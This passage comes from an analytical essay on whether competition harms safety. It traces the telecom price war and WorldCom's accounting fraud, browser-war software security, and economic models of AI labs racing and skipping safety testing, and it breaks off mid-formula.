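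Lenders took large losses as well. Covad, which sold high-speed internet lines wholesale, gave its bondholders 19 cents on the dollar and a 15 percent stake in exchange for $1.4 billion of debt, as eWeek's *DSL Failures Illustrate Telecom Act Problems* (2001) reported. The industry also shed about 300,000 jobs, a quarter of its total, after WorldCom collapsed. Walsh (2021), in *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud*, describes research by Jung Ho Choi, an accounting professor at Stanford, which found that when executive fraud shuts down a company, the lowest-paid employees suffer most, especially in what they earn afterwards.

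Most customers of the big bankrupt carriers kept their service, but some customers of smaller ones didn't. When NorthPoint, a competitor of Covad's, switched off its network in March 2001, about 100,000 lines went dead. AT&T had bought NorthPoint's equipment but not taken on its customers.

### How the price war reached WorldCom's accounts

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21, 2002. It had $104 billion of assets on its books, more than $30 billion of annual revenue and 60,000 employees, according to Kaplan and Kiron (2005). The company later wrote off about $80 billion of those assets. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), prepared for WorldCom's board, found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries.

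Most of the fraud concerned line costs, which WorldCom paid to carry calls and data, largely over other companies' networks. These costs made up about half of its expenses, and investors closely watched their ratio to revenue. WorldCom had expected traffic to boom and signed long leases for capacity, with heavy penalties for leaving early. By mid-2000 the traffic hadn't come. New entrants and failing companies were slashing their rates, and WorldCom had to cut its own. Its costs were fixed while revenue per call fell, so the ratio of line costs to revenue rose.

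In July 2000 a manager in WorldCom's accounting department suggested recording the cost of the unused capacity as an asset, which would spread it over years instead of deducting it from profit at once. His superiors replied that they could find no support for this in accounting rules. On April 17, 2001, managers reported that they had looked everywhere for savings and that line costs were still about 50 percent of revenue. Nine days later WorldCom announced a ratio of 42 percent, having moved $544 million of line costs into its asset accounts.

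Price pressure helps explain the timing, but Beresford and colleagues mainly blame WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and how he ran the company. He had borrowed heavily against his shares and needed their price to stay high. The false entries also began in 1999, before the worst of the price war, and Sprint, which faced the same market, reported line costs averaging over 49 percent. Still, managers at Global Crossing also inflated their company's revenue, by swapping network capacity with other carriers.

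WorldCom's fraud then made the price war worse. *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets* (Sadka, 2006) argues that a firm that falsely reports low costs must price as if they were real, because investors expect a low-cost firm to cut prices and take customers, and would ask questions if it didn't. Its honest competitors then face a lower market price, whether or not they believe its accounts. Customers gain for a while, but in the model the fraudulent firm and its competitors together lose more than customers gain.

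During 2000 and 2001, WorldCom gained market share from AT&T and Sprint in most of its markets, although its true results were much worse than theirs. After its fraud came out, its 2003 sales fell much further than its competitors' did. Because there were only three large firms and a price war was already under way, nobody can say how much of the price decline the fraud caused. But bandwidth was cheap partly because WorldCom was hiding costs, and nobody could have known that from falling prices alone.

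### Reliability under competition

For telephone companies, safety mostly meant a network that kept working, above all when somebody dialled 911. A carrier under the same pressure could have saved money by neglecting maintenance, which customers can't see either. At WorldCom, at least, the cheating was in the finance department, and Beresford and colleagues found that it did not involve the company's network, technology or engineering.

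Regulators had begun to collect better data after a run of large failures in 1990 and 1991. The most spectacular was AT&T's nationwide breakdown of 1990, when systems meant to keep information about one failed switch consistent disrupted the wider network. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, asked telephone companies about every outage in those two years that had lasted at least 15 minutes and affected at least 10,000 customers. The companies reported more than 1,000, affecting over 69 million customers. About 80 percent occurred at local companies, which were still mostly monopolies and mainly blamed hardware and software. Long-distance companies mainly blamed cut cables. The local companies' larger share of outages is little evidence for or against monopoly, because they ran far more equipment.

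From 1992 the FCC required reports on outages affecting more than 30,000 customers. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, classified the reports from April 1992 to March 1994 by cause. He weighted each outage by the number of customers affected times its length in minutes.

| Cause | Outages | Share of customer-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 44% |
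| Acts of nature | 32 | 18% |
| Errors by outsiders, mostly cable cuts | 73 | 14% |
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% |

Software did surprisingly little harm, given that a single switch could contain several million lines of code. Kuhn attributes this to error detection and correction, which took up about half of that code, to the network's ability to route calls around a broken part, and to operators who watched the switches day and night. These safeguards cost money and don't attract customers, so a company in a price war might be tempted to cut back on them.

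Kuhn's table implies that telephone outages averaged about half an hour per line each year, leaving out overloads, where the reports count many customers who weren't trying to make a call. The remaining losses come to about 9.6 billion customer-minutes over two years, and the country had roughly 150 million lines. That is somewhat worse than Kuhn's own estimate of more than 99.999 percent availability, which would mean about five minutes a year without service. It is still a very good result and gives a baseline from just before the 1996 Act.

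There is less evidence on what happened next. The industry's own reliability committee described the network as good and stable in a report covering the period to June 1998. *Latest outage analysis from the telephone companies* (Donelan, 1998), a network engineer's reading of the same report, pointed out that cable cuts, power problems in telephone exchanges and procedural errors were all increasing. In another report, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *On another topic*, the committee estimated that damage to cables and other facilities had cut off about 33 million customers over three years, for an average of five hours.

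Competition may have contributed to the cable cuts. A dozen companies digging up the same streets will hit buried cables more often than one company would, and a second cable laid beside the first offers little protection, because one excavator can cut both. But the network was also growing, so there was more cable to cut. The published trends don't separate these effects, and Kuhn's figures don't show how many failed calls were emergencies.

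Newer kinds of carrier were also harder to monitor. Advisers to the FCC found that only the local and long-distance telephone companies shared information about outages and their causes with the rest of the industry. Mobile and satellite companies investigated their own failures without sharing what they learned. As customers moved to new networks, the old arrangements for sharing information about outages covered a smaller share of the services people used.

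The internet was less reliable than the telephone network, as Odlyzko noted, but it grew much faster. Its open standards let people introduce new services quickly, and customers evidently accepted worse reliability in return. That was a sensible trade-off for most uses, but it means that an innovation's success in the market isn't evidence that safety held up.

### From hundreds of carriers to a few

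The messy period was short. The number of competing local carriers fell from 330 to 150 in the year to 2001. In February 2002, the Los Angeles Times article *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom* called the collapse "a perfectly normal shakeout". The survivors then merged, as often happens after a shakeout. In 2000 the Justice Department had refused to approve WorldCom's merger with Sprint on terms the companies would accept, but regulators were more accommodating after the crash. SBC, one of the Baby Bells, bought its former parent AT&T in 2005 and took its name, then bought another Bell, BellSouth, in 2006. Verizon, also descended from the Bells, bought what remained of WorldCom. Level 3, a fibre company that had survived the crash with help from Warren Buffett, bought Global Crossing in 2011, and another telephone company bought Level 3 in 2017.

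Dreazen expected the glut of unused capacity to prevent any new fibre company from raising money in the foreseeable future, however good its technology. A price war can therefore end up protecting the surviving companies from new competition. The chief operating officer of MetTel, a business telecoms company, said in Fierce Network's *Telecom Act at 30* (2026) that the Act had certainly lowered prices and sped up innovation, but that competition had proved difficult to sustain.

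People who worked on the Act disagree about whether it had to end this way. Mignon Clyburn, a former FCC commissioner, said at a 2026 panel covered in Community Networks' *Thirty Years Later, the Telecom Act's Legacy Remains Unfinished* that litigation shaped much of what the Act became. On that view, the entrants might have lasted longer if the Bells had spent less time fighting the rules in court. The economist Mark Jamison draws nearly the opposite lesson in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), arguing that the Act's lasting successes came from removing legal barriers and that its worst provisions tried to manage competition.

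The telephone companies' most durable challengers were cable television companies, which already had their own wires into people's homes and began selling internet access over them. Most companies that rented the Bells' lines disappeared. Many rivals had made bandwidth cheap, but within about ten years they gave way to a few large firms. Anyone who relies on a messy market to keep power dispersed needs a reason to expect new entrants after the crash, or regulators who will refuse mergers even when the companies proposing them are weak.

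## Browsers and Windows: what rivalry did to software security

Nobody recorded enough about telephone outages to tell whether the price war of the 1990s made them worse. Software security is better documented, because people who find a flaw often note when they told the manufacturer and when it released a patch (a fix sent to users). Researchers can also compare the same company with and without strong competition, because Microsoft fought hard over web browsers from 1995, had almost no competition by 2002, and faced serious rivals again a few years later.

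### Netscape against Microsoft

Netscape, a start-up, released its browser Navigator in December 1994 and soon had most of the market. Microsoft licensed another company's code and released Internet Explorer in August 1995. By the autumn of 1997 both browsers had reached version 4. Microsoft gave its browser away. Both companies added many features for web designers to each version, and designers who used them might build pages that worked properly in only one browser. Brendan Eich wrote the first version of JavaScript at Netscape in ten days, and the language still runs most interactive web pages.

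Security got less attention. In September 1995 two graduate students at Berkeley showed that Navigator's encryption, which was supposed to protect credit card numbers, relied on a secret number they could work out in under a minute, because it was derived from the time of day and a few other guessable values. The discovery made the newspapers. Netscape quickly fixed the flaw, and a month later it began rewarding people who reported bugs. In 1996 Microsoft introduced ActiveX, which let a web page install a program with the same powers as any other software on the computer. The main safeguard was a digital signature that identified the program's publisher, and the user had to decide whether to trust that publisher. Early in 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, demonstrated an ActiveX program that ordered bank transfers through the victim's accounting software.

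### Why it paid to ship first

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that such neglect was rational. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, partly because other companies write add-ons for it. The first copy may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing, so firms selling the same thing would drive the price toward zero. Users who have invested in one program also find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, and an early lead helps decide which. Anderson summed up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", since a company that spends an extra month on security may lose the whole market, not just a month's sales.

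Security could even make a product less attractive. A company trying to establish an operating system needs other firms to write applications for it, and strict controls on what applications can do make them harder to write. Windows 95 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with privileges that made those controls irrelevant.

Buyers didn't punish weak security because they couldn't see it. Anderson borrowed George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000, the average. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, buyers realize only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. A later paper by Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), applies this to programmers,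 who earn nothing extra for strengthening code if most users can't tell good security from bad.

Certification, which should help, can fail for a similar reason. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products, the manufacturer pays the evaluator and can shop around for the one who asks the fewest questions, so competition among evaluators lowers the standard. Liability worked better in one of his examples. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

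His argument is about one kind of competition, in which companies hurry because they expect the winner to keep the market. If customers could leave easily, arriving first would be worth less and a reputation for poor security would do more damage. His argument also doesn't show that the winner would have to get security right by version 3.

### Internet Explorer without a rival

In *United States v. Microsoft*, filed in May 1998, the Justice Department and a group of states accused Microsoft of trying to crush Netscape to protect Windows. A browser that could run applications on any computer might have made the operating system less important. Microsoft's contracts kept PC makers from removing Internet Explorer and induced internet providers to favour it over Navigator. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, also found that Microsoft had harmed security by mixing browser code into Windows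 98 more tightly than any benefit to users required, which made it easier for a virus that entered through the browser to infect the rest of the system.

In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, but threw out Jackson's order to split up the company. The case ended in a settlement that made Microsoft share technical information with rivals. Like AT&T before it, Microsoft had argued against opening up on safety grounds. Jim Allchin, a senior executive, testified in 2002 that some of the proposed disclosures could endanger national security. The settlement let the company withhold details whose disclosure would compromise certain security systems.

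By then Netscape had lost, and Internet Explorer had well over 90 percent of users. Microsoft, which had once produced four versions in little over two years, released version 6 in August 2001 and did not release version 7 until October 2006. It kept patching version 6, and a large update to Windows XP in 2004 made the browser safer, though not for people with older versions of Windows. The slowdown in new versions fits Kenneth Arrow's argument about monopolists, since a better browser would mostly have replaced one that people already used.

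### The worms and the memo

Meanwhile attackers were writing worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. In July 2001 Code Red infected some 359,000 web servers running Microsoft software in about 14 hours. Nimda followed in September and spread partly through a flaw in Internet Explorer. In January 2003 Slammer reached most of the vulnerable database servers on the internet within ten minutes, disrupting cash machines and an emergency call centre. Blaster infected millions of PCs that August.

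In January 2002, after the first two of these attacks, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The company then halted most Windows development for about two months while more than 8,000 employees took security training and reviewed old code.

The review was a huge safety investment by a monopolist, and defenders of large firms can fairly argue that a company fighting for survival might not have been able to afford it. But Microsoft had competition in web servers, where the free program Apache was ahead of its product. In September 2001 the research firm Gartner had advised companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look for alternatives, so Microsoft's corporate customers had seen the damage and could leave. The review also missed the flaw that Blaster exploited, which was still present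 in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to ship after the review.

### One flaw in every machine

Six weeks after Blaster, seven security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's monopoly was dangerous. They compared an operating system used on nearly every computer to a field planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy everything. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, they wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy and wanted Microsoft to publish certain technical specifications.

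A trade association of Microsoft's competitors published the report, which is a reason to read it carefully. The security company @stake fired Dan Geer over it. According to EDRi, @stake said he hadn't obtained its approval, and CRN's *Security Guru* noted that Microsoft was a major client.

The report argued that a dominant firm has little reason to make its product secure. It also argued that when everyone uses the same product, they are all exposed to the same flaws, which is true even if the firm does its best. Suppose that any operating system has a 10 percent chance each year of a flaw that lets a worm disable every machine using it. If everyone uses one system, there is a 10 percent chance of losing every machine. If three systems each have a third of the users and their flaws are independent, the chance of losing at least a third of the machines rises to 27 percent, but the chance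 of losing all of them falls to 0.1 percent. The average loss is the same in both cases. Diversity therefore helps when one total failure would be much worse than several partial ones, but only if the systems fail independently, which is also uncertain for rival AI models.

In 2017, the malicious programs WannaCry and Petya hit hospitals, ports and telecoms companies around the world. Both affected only Windows machines. Jo (2017) points out in *The effect of competition intensity on software security* that Microsoft had released the patch two months before the first attack. The shared flaw did enormous damage even though the dominant company had already fixed it for anyone who installed the update.

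### Firefox and Chrome

In June 2004 attackers planted code on legitimate websites that infected the computers of visitors using Internet Explorer. The US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers as one possible defence. That November Mozilla, a non-profit that had grown out of Netscape's published code, released Firefox 1.0. Microsoft had said in 2003 that future browsers would come only with new versions of Windows, but three months after Firefox appeared, Gates announced that Internet Explorer 7 would be available for Windows XP and presented it as a security improvement.

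Google released Chrome in September 2008. It ran code from web pages in a "sandbox", which limited the code's access to the rest of the computer, and installed its own updates without prompting the user. Google advertised the browser's security alongside its speed and simplicity. Firefox later adopted both sandboxing and automatic updates.

The second browser contest thus seems to have been much better for security than the first. One reason is that the companies were now competing for people who already had a browser and had heard why they might want a safer one. Rivalry was not the only cause, since Microsoft's own security programme had begun earlier and everyone now knew what worms could do.

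### Do rivals patch faster?

Economists have tried to measure the effect of rivalry on security by how long companies take to issue patches. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared patching times when more or fewer vendors shared a flaw, using data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. Vendors patched faster when direct rivals shared the flaw, and also when companies in other markets did.

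The second result makes sense because attackers can learn from one company's patch where to look in everybody else's software. An earlier conference version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), estimated that this threat of disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days, and that competition for customers, who could compare how quickly vendors responded, brought them forward by 52 days on average. A product with 10 percent more sales also received its patch about 2.5 days sooner. Writing a patch costs much the same for a thousand users as for a million, so a market split among many small sellers has a disadvantage even if rivalry helps.

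Jo's study of browsers seems to find the opposite. It begins with a model in which browsers are free and each user brings in some advertising revenue. Some users never switch, and the rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. Each company then chooses a level of security equal to

√[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where n is the number of companies, B the share of users who never switch, a the revenue per user and φ a measure of what security costs. The term (n − 1)/n² is 0.25 with two companies and 0.11 with eight, so security falls by about a third. Together the eight companies spend 75 percent more than the two would, but they duplicate one another's work and each user gets a less secure browser. With only one company the term is zero. A monopolist spends nothing on security in this model, because its users have nowhere else to go.

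Jo tested the model on 586 cases in which a browser maker patched a flaw between 2007 and 2016. The cases came from three programmes that find or buy information about flaws and report them confidentially to the manufacturer. Patches took 100 days on average. After adjusting for the severity and type of flaw, the age of the software, the company and the date, Jo found that patches came about five days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), finds a relationship in the same direction in data from 2009 to 2018.

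Five days in a hundred is a small effect, and the evidence for it is fragile. Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 cases and Chrome for only 32, although Chrome had 30 percent of the browser flaws in the US government's public database. The result therefore mostly describes how Microsoft's speed changed over a decade. The number of competitors, counting every browser with more than 0.5 percent of users, stayed between four and eight during that time. Anything else that changed gradually at Microsoft could look like an effect of competition, and Jo's adjustment for a steady trend would account for only part of it.

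Another estimate is larger but has a worse problem. Patches appeared to come about 50 days sooner when the flaw became public within the reporting programme's normal deadline. But the programmes generally publish a flaw once a patch exists, so a fast patch causes early publication. Some of the 50 days must reflect this reverse effect, and including the variable may also distort the estimate for competition. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2005) estimates that immediate publication brings patches forward by about 29 days, which is still more than Jo's estimate for a competitor. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues) found that vendors also patched faster under legislative pressure.

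Jo's study doesn't support monopoly either. Its data include no market with fewer than four browsers. Jo also reports that the benefit of concentration shrinks or reverses for a browser with more than 40 percent of users. In one regression, the company behind such a browser takes about 21 percent longer to patch a flaw when it has one fewer competitor. That would fit the history of Internet Explorer, but it needs confirmation, because the same regression implies that severe flaws take longer to patch and that patching slowed over the years. Jo's other regressions show the opposite on both points.

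Patching speed is also an incomplete measure of safety. Microsoft had already released patches for the flaws behind Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Blaster when those worms struck. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 1,593 flaws in ten Windows applications on 8.4 million computers, found that typically no more than 14 percent of affected machines had the patch by the time attackers had tools to exploit a flaw. Chrome's automatic updates may have protected more people than writing patches several days faster would have. Patching data also don't measure the protection provided by the sandbox, which limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet.

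### When buyers can see the difference

The two sets of results may differ because of what customers could observe. When several vendors share a publicly known flaw, customers can see who fixes it first. The flaws in Jo's sample usually belonged to one browser, and the programmes normally kept them secret until the patch was ready. Users had no comparable deadline by which to judge Microsoft against Mozilla, so each company had much less to gain over its rival by patching quickly.

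Security doesn't always improve when customers can judge it, however. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) considers two companies whose products attract more hackers as they gain more users. Customers who can judge security hesitate to join the bigger product, so a price cut wins fewer of them and both companies can charge more. Better security removes that hesitation and sets off a price war, which gives both companies a reason to limit security. Suppose that half of customers can judge security, and that hackers' gains, damage to a company, damage to each customer and the cost of security all equal 1 in the model's units. An attack then fails 37 percent of the time, while the best level for society would be 60 percent. Because weak security also invites more attacks, about two and a half times as many succeed as at that best level. If every customer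 could judge security, attacks would fail only 33 percent of the time.

That perverse result depends on everyone already buying from one company or the other. If better security also attracts new customers, informed buyers can push investment up. They also do so when products are free and funded by advertising, because companies can then use security to take users from a rival without starting a price war. Companies may even spend more on security than is best for society. Browsers after 2004 fit this description well.

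The number of companies has opposite effects in the two models. In Jo's model, where browsers are free, a monopolist neglects security, two companies provide the most, and further entry reduces it. In de Cornière and Taylor's model with prices, a monopolist can choose the level of security that is best for society, because customers will pay more for a safer product. A second company makes the outcome worse, and a third improves it. Neither model gives a general reason to want more or fewer companies.

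*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that decides when to release a product and how much to spend on patching it. In the model, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because customers would gain from having the product sooner. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers always releases earlier than the monopolist would, with more bugs, but it also invests more in patches. Anderson's complaint about rushed releases and the finding that rivals patch faster can therefore both be true of the same company.

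AI developers are racing for a new market, which is worrying if Anderson is right. But Jason Furman observes that AI customers switch easily, so releasing first is less likely to secure the market. Selling first and fixing later is reasonable when the early bugs do little harm and users can install the fix. It is much less reasonable for an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall it.

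## Economic models and an experiment on racing developers

Economists who model AI developers usually add the possibility of a disaster that hurts every developer, including the one that caused it. The models of software security left this out. Even with this shared risk, two labs that see the danger clearly can still skip their tests, as a small example shows.

### Two labs and a month of testing

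Two equally able labs compete for a market worth 100 to the winner. Each can spend another month testing its model or skip the month. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, while a lab that skips alone wins with 70 percent. Each skipped month adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that costs each lab an amount L. When L is 200, the labs can expect these results, with lab A's first:

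| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50 and 50 | 20 and 60 |
| A skips | 60 and 20 | 30 and 30 |

If A alone skips testing, it expects 70 from the prize and loses 10 to the risk of disaster (5 percent of 200), which leaves 60. B expects 30 minus the same 10, which leaves 20. If both skip, the chance of disaster is 10 percent and each expects 50 minus 20, or 30. Whatever B does, A is 10 better off skipping, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and expect 30 each, although they would expect 50 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the race to the bottom.

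A lab skips whenever the prize times its extra chance of winning exceeds its own loss times the extra chance of disaster:

0.20 × 100 > 0.05 × L

The two sides are equal when L is 400, and above that both labs test. The left side is the first-mover advantage. If skipping raised a lab's chance of winning only to 55 percent, any L above 100 would make both test. So a market where customers switch easily needs less deterrence than one where an early lead lasts.

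A single owner of both labs would test at any positive L, because skipping would only move the prize from one of its labs to the other. This result depends on the prize being fixed in size. The example leaves out any benefit to the owner or the public of having the product a month sooner.

L covers only a lab's own losses, such as customers, reputation and the damages it has to pay. Suppose the disaster does 2,000 of harm, with 200 falling on each lab and 1,600 on outsiders. Each month of testing a lab skips then causes 100 of expected harm, equal to the value of the whole prize, but the lab counts only 10 of it. Liability adds outsiders' losses to L by making labs pay for them. To make both labs test in this example, courts would have to charge each a little over 200 more, or about a quarter of the outsiders' losses in total. That might not happen if a lab owned too little to pay, or if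 victims could prove their case only half the time, since a judgment of 300 would then add only 150 to L. Only real lawsuits can show how much courts raise L in practice.

### When cutting safety wins the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins the race. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

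Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster. At e = 0, it doesn't care who wins and has no reason to cut safety.

The maximum μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 2, the ablest possible team leads the least able by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

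| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

When nobody knows anyone's ability, n teams each choose a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to the maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers safety because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins. With five equal teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so each discounts the danger it creates by 80 percent.

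More information can make the race more dangerous, a result that surprised the model's inventors. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's ability is public, the leader also knows exactly how much safety it can choose and still win. If it leads by 0.3 and e is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and disaster follows 70 percent of the time. A close competitor therefore raises the risk of disaster even if it never wins.

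Secrecy isn't always safer, however. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The two results are compatible because not knowing rivals' capabilities may calm firms that are racing anyway, while firms that want to slow down together need to see what the others are doing.

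Adding teams can also reduce the danger. At μ = 10, when each team knows only its own ability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. This result could support having many competitors if talent matters far more than cutting corners in AI development, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

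### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) derives this trade-off from limited resources. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm in reaching AGI.

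If more firms share the same total industry resources, each puts a larger part of its budget into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

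Suppose nine firms are racing to build AGI, with a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm, racing or not, would lose 200. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 80, because its expected gain is 40 and its expected loss is 120. A tenth firm that stays out expects to lose 120. If it enters with a one in ten chance of winning and hardly changes the danger, it expects to lose about 116. It therefore enters, even though it would be better off if the whole race stopped.

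Bueno de Mesquita suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development. In this model, a firm can gain from a rule that binds it, as long as the rule binds everyone else too. AT&T, by contrast, wanted rules that would keep its rivals off the network.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe when there are few competitors, because firms can use the resources for both speed and safety, but raises it when the number of firms is above the critical number. Limits on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in a concentrated market. The model also offers some support for mergers, binding commitments to caution and a cautious public AGI project, though each helps only in some circumstances.

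The assumption that labs share a fixed pool of resources fits the break-up of a large lab better than the arrival of a new one, because new labs bring new investors. It may still be roughly right for a short period in which labs compete for the same chips and the same few researchers. But the pool can grow quickly over several years when investors are enthusiastic, as it did in the telecoms boom.

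### Releasing first, or waiting for a rival to try

In practice, a lab that delays release may learn more about safety, either from its own tests or from what happens to a competitor. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release a product immediately or test it for one more period. The tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. Releasing a product reveals to everyone whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws its product if it proves unsafe.

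In the model, a firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this advantage in AI: users supply data that improve the product, a lab can use its best model to help build the next one, and customers find it harder to switch once an AI assistant has learned their habits. The firms' risks are also correlated because both use similar methods, so an unsafe product at one makes an unsafe product at the other more likely.

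The interaction of these features is easiest to see when tests are perfect, so that releasing early has no benefit for the two firms taken together. In a simple example, a safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases alone without testing then expects to lose 0.10 in the first period. In return, it keeps 80 percent of the market instead of half, but this advantage matters only if both products are safe, because otherwise the two firms don't compete.

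If the risks are independent, both products are safe about 20 percent of the time and the advantage is worth 0.06. This is less than the loss of 0.10, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But a firm that expects its rival to release would lose only 0.05 by releasing too, because the two would share the first period's market and its loss. This is less than 0.06, so it will release. Both firms waiting and both firms releasing are therefore stable outcomes. Choi and colleagues call the second, which is worse, a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

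If the risks are perfectly correlated, both products are safe 45 percent of the time. The first-mover advantage is then worth 0.135, and both firms release early whatever they expect the other to do. With a smaller first-mover share of 60 percent, it would be worth only 0.045 and both would wait. Besides exposing everyone to the same flaws, similar technology therefore gives firms a stronger reason to rush, because a firm that believes its own product is safe must expect its rival's to be safe too.

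With less reliable tests, competition can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, the chance of an unsafe product is 60 percent, tests catch three quarters of unsafe products and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If one firm releases early, their combined expected payoff is 0.20, compared with 0.14 if both wait. But the first mover gets only 0.04, while its rival gets 0.16 because it can see what happens before deciding whether to copy. Each would get 0.07 if both waited, so neither goes first.

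A race to the bottom is thus most likely when the danger is moderate. If the danger is small, the firms would want to release early even if they coordinated. As it grows, the model predicts races, then excessive waiting, and finally no early releases. "Excessive" here means longer than would maximize the firms' joint profit, and the public may well prefer the wait.

The benefit of letting someone go first depends on being able to withdraw a bad product, so the model doesn't fit open-weight releases or a catastrophe beyond human control.

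Choi and colleagues also calculate how much liability a firm should face, starting with a monopolist. The firm weighs a profit of 1 against its liability L. Society weighs the profit plus the benefit to consumers, 1 + C, against the whole harm, D. The two choices agree when

L = D/(1 + C)

so that the firm bears the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If consumers gain 4 for every 1 of profit and a disaster does 1,000 of harm, the right liability is 200. Charging the firm the full 1,000 would lead it to hold back worthwhile products, because it would bear all of the harm and receive only a fifth of the benefit.

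If a price war leaves firms with 1 percent of the total benefit, the same formula sets their liability at 1 percent of the harm. Yet two competitors may release too early even under the level of liability that is right for a monopolist, because each also gains by taking the other's customers. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and making the technologies less alike. They think direct regulation of risky releases may be justified where governments can't do this.

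### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race with a model of three labs. It covers the period from when AI automates the engineering work of AI research to when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A faster lab earns income sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. But it also reaches each new level of capability with less safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

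| Who sets the pace | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three separate labs, with a prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

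Even a share of 0.06 percent is substantial after 69 months, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. By then, each lab has almost 3,000 times as much as it started with.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer an extra month must make the world before a lab will accept the delay. He measures this as a reduction in the danger added up over the whole period. For racing labs, the required reduction is

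N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

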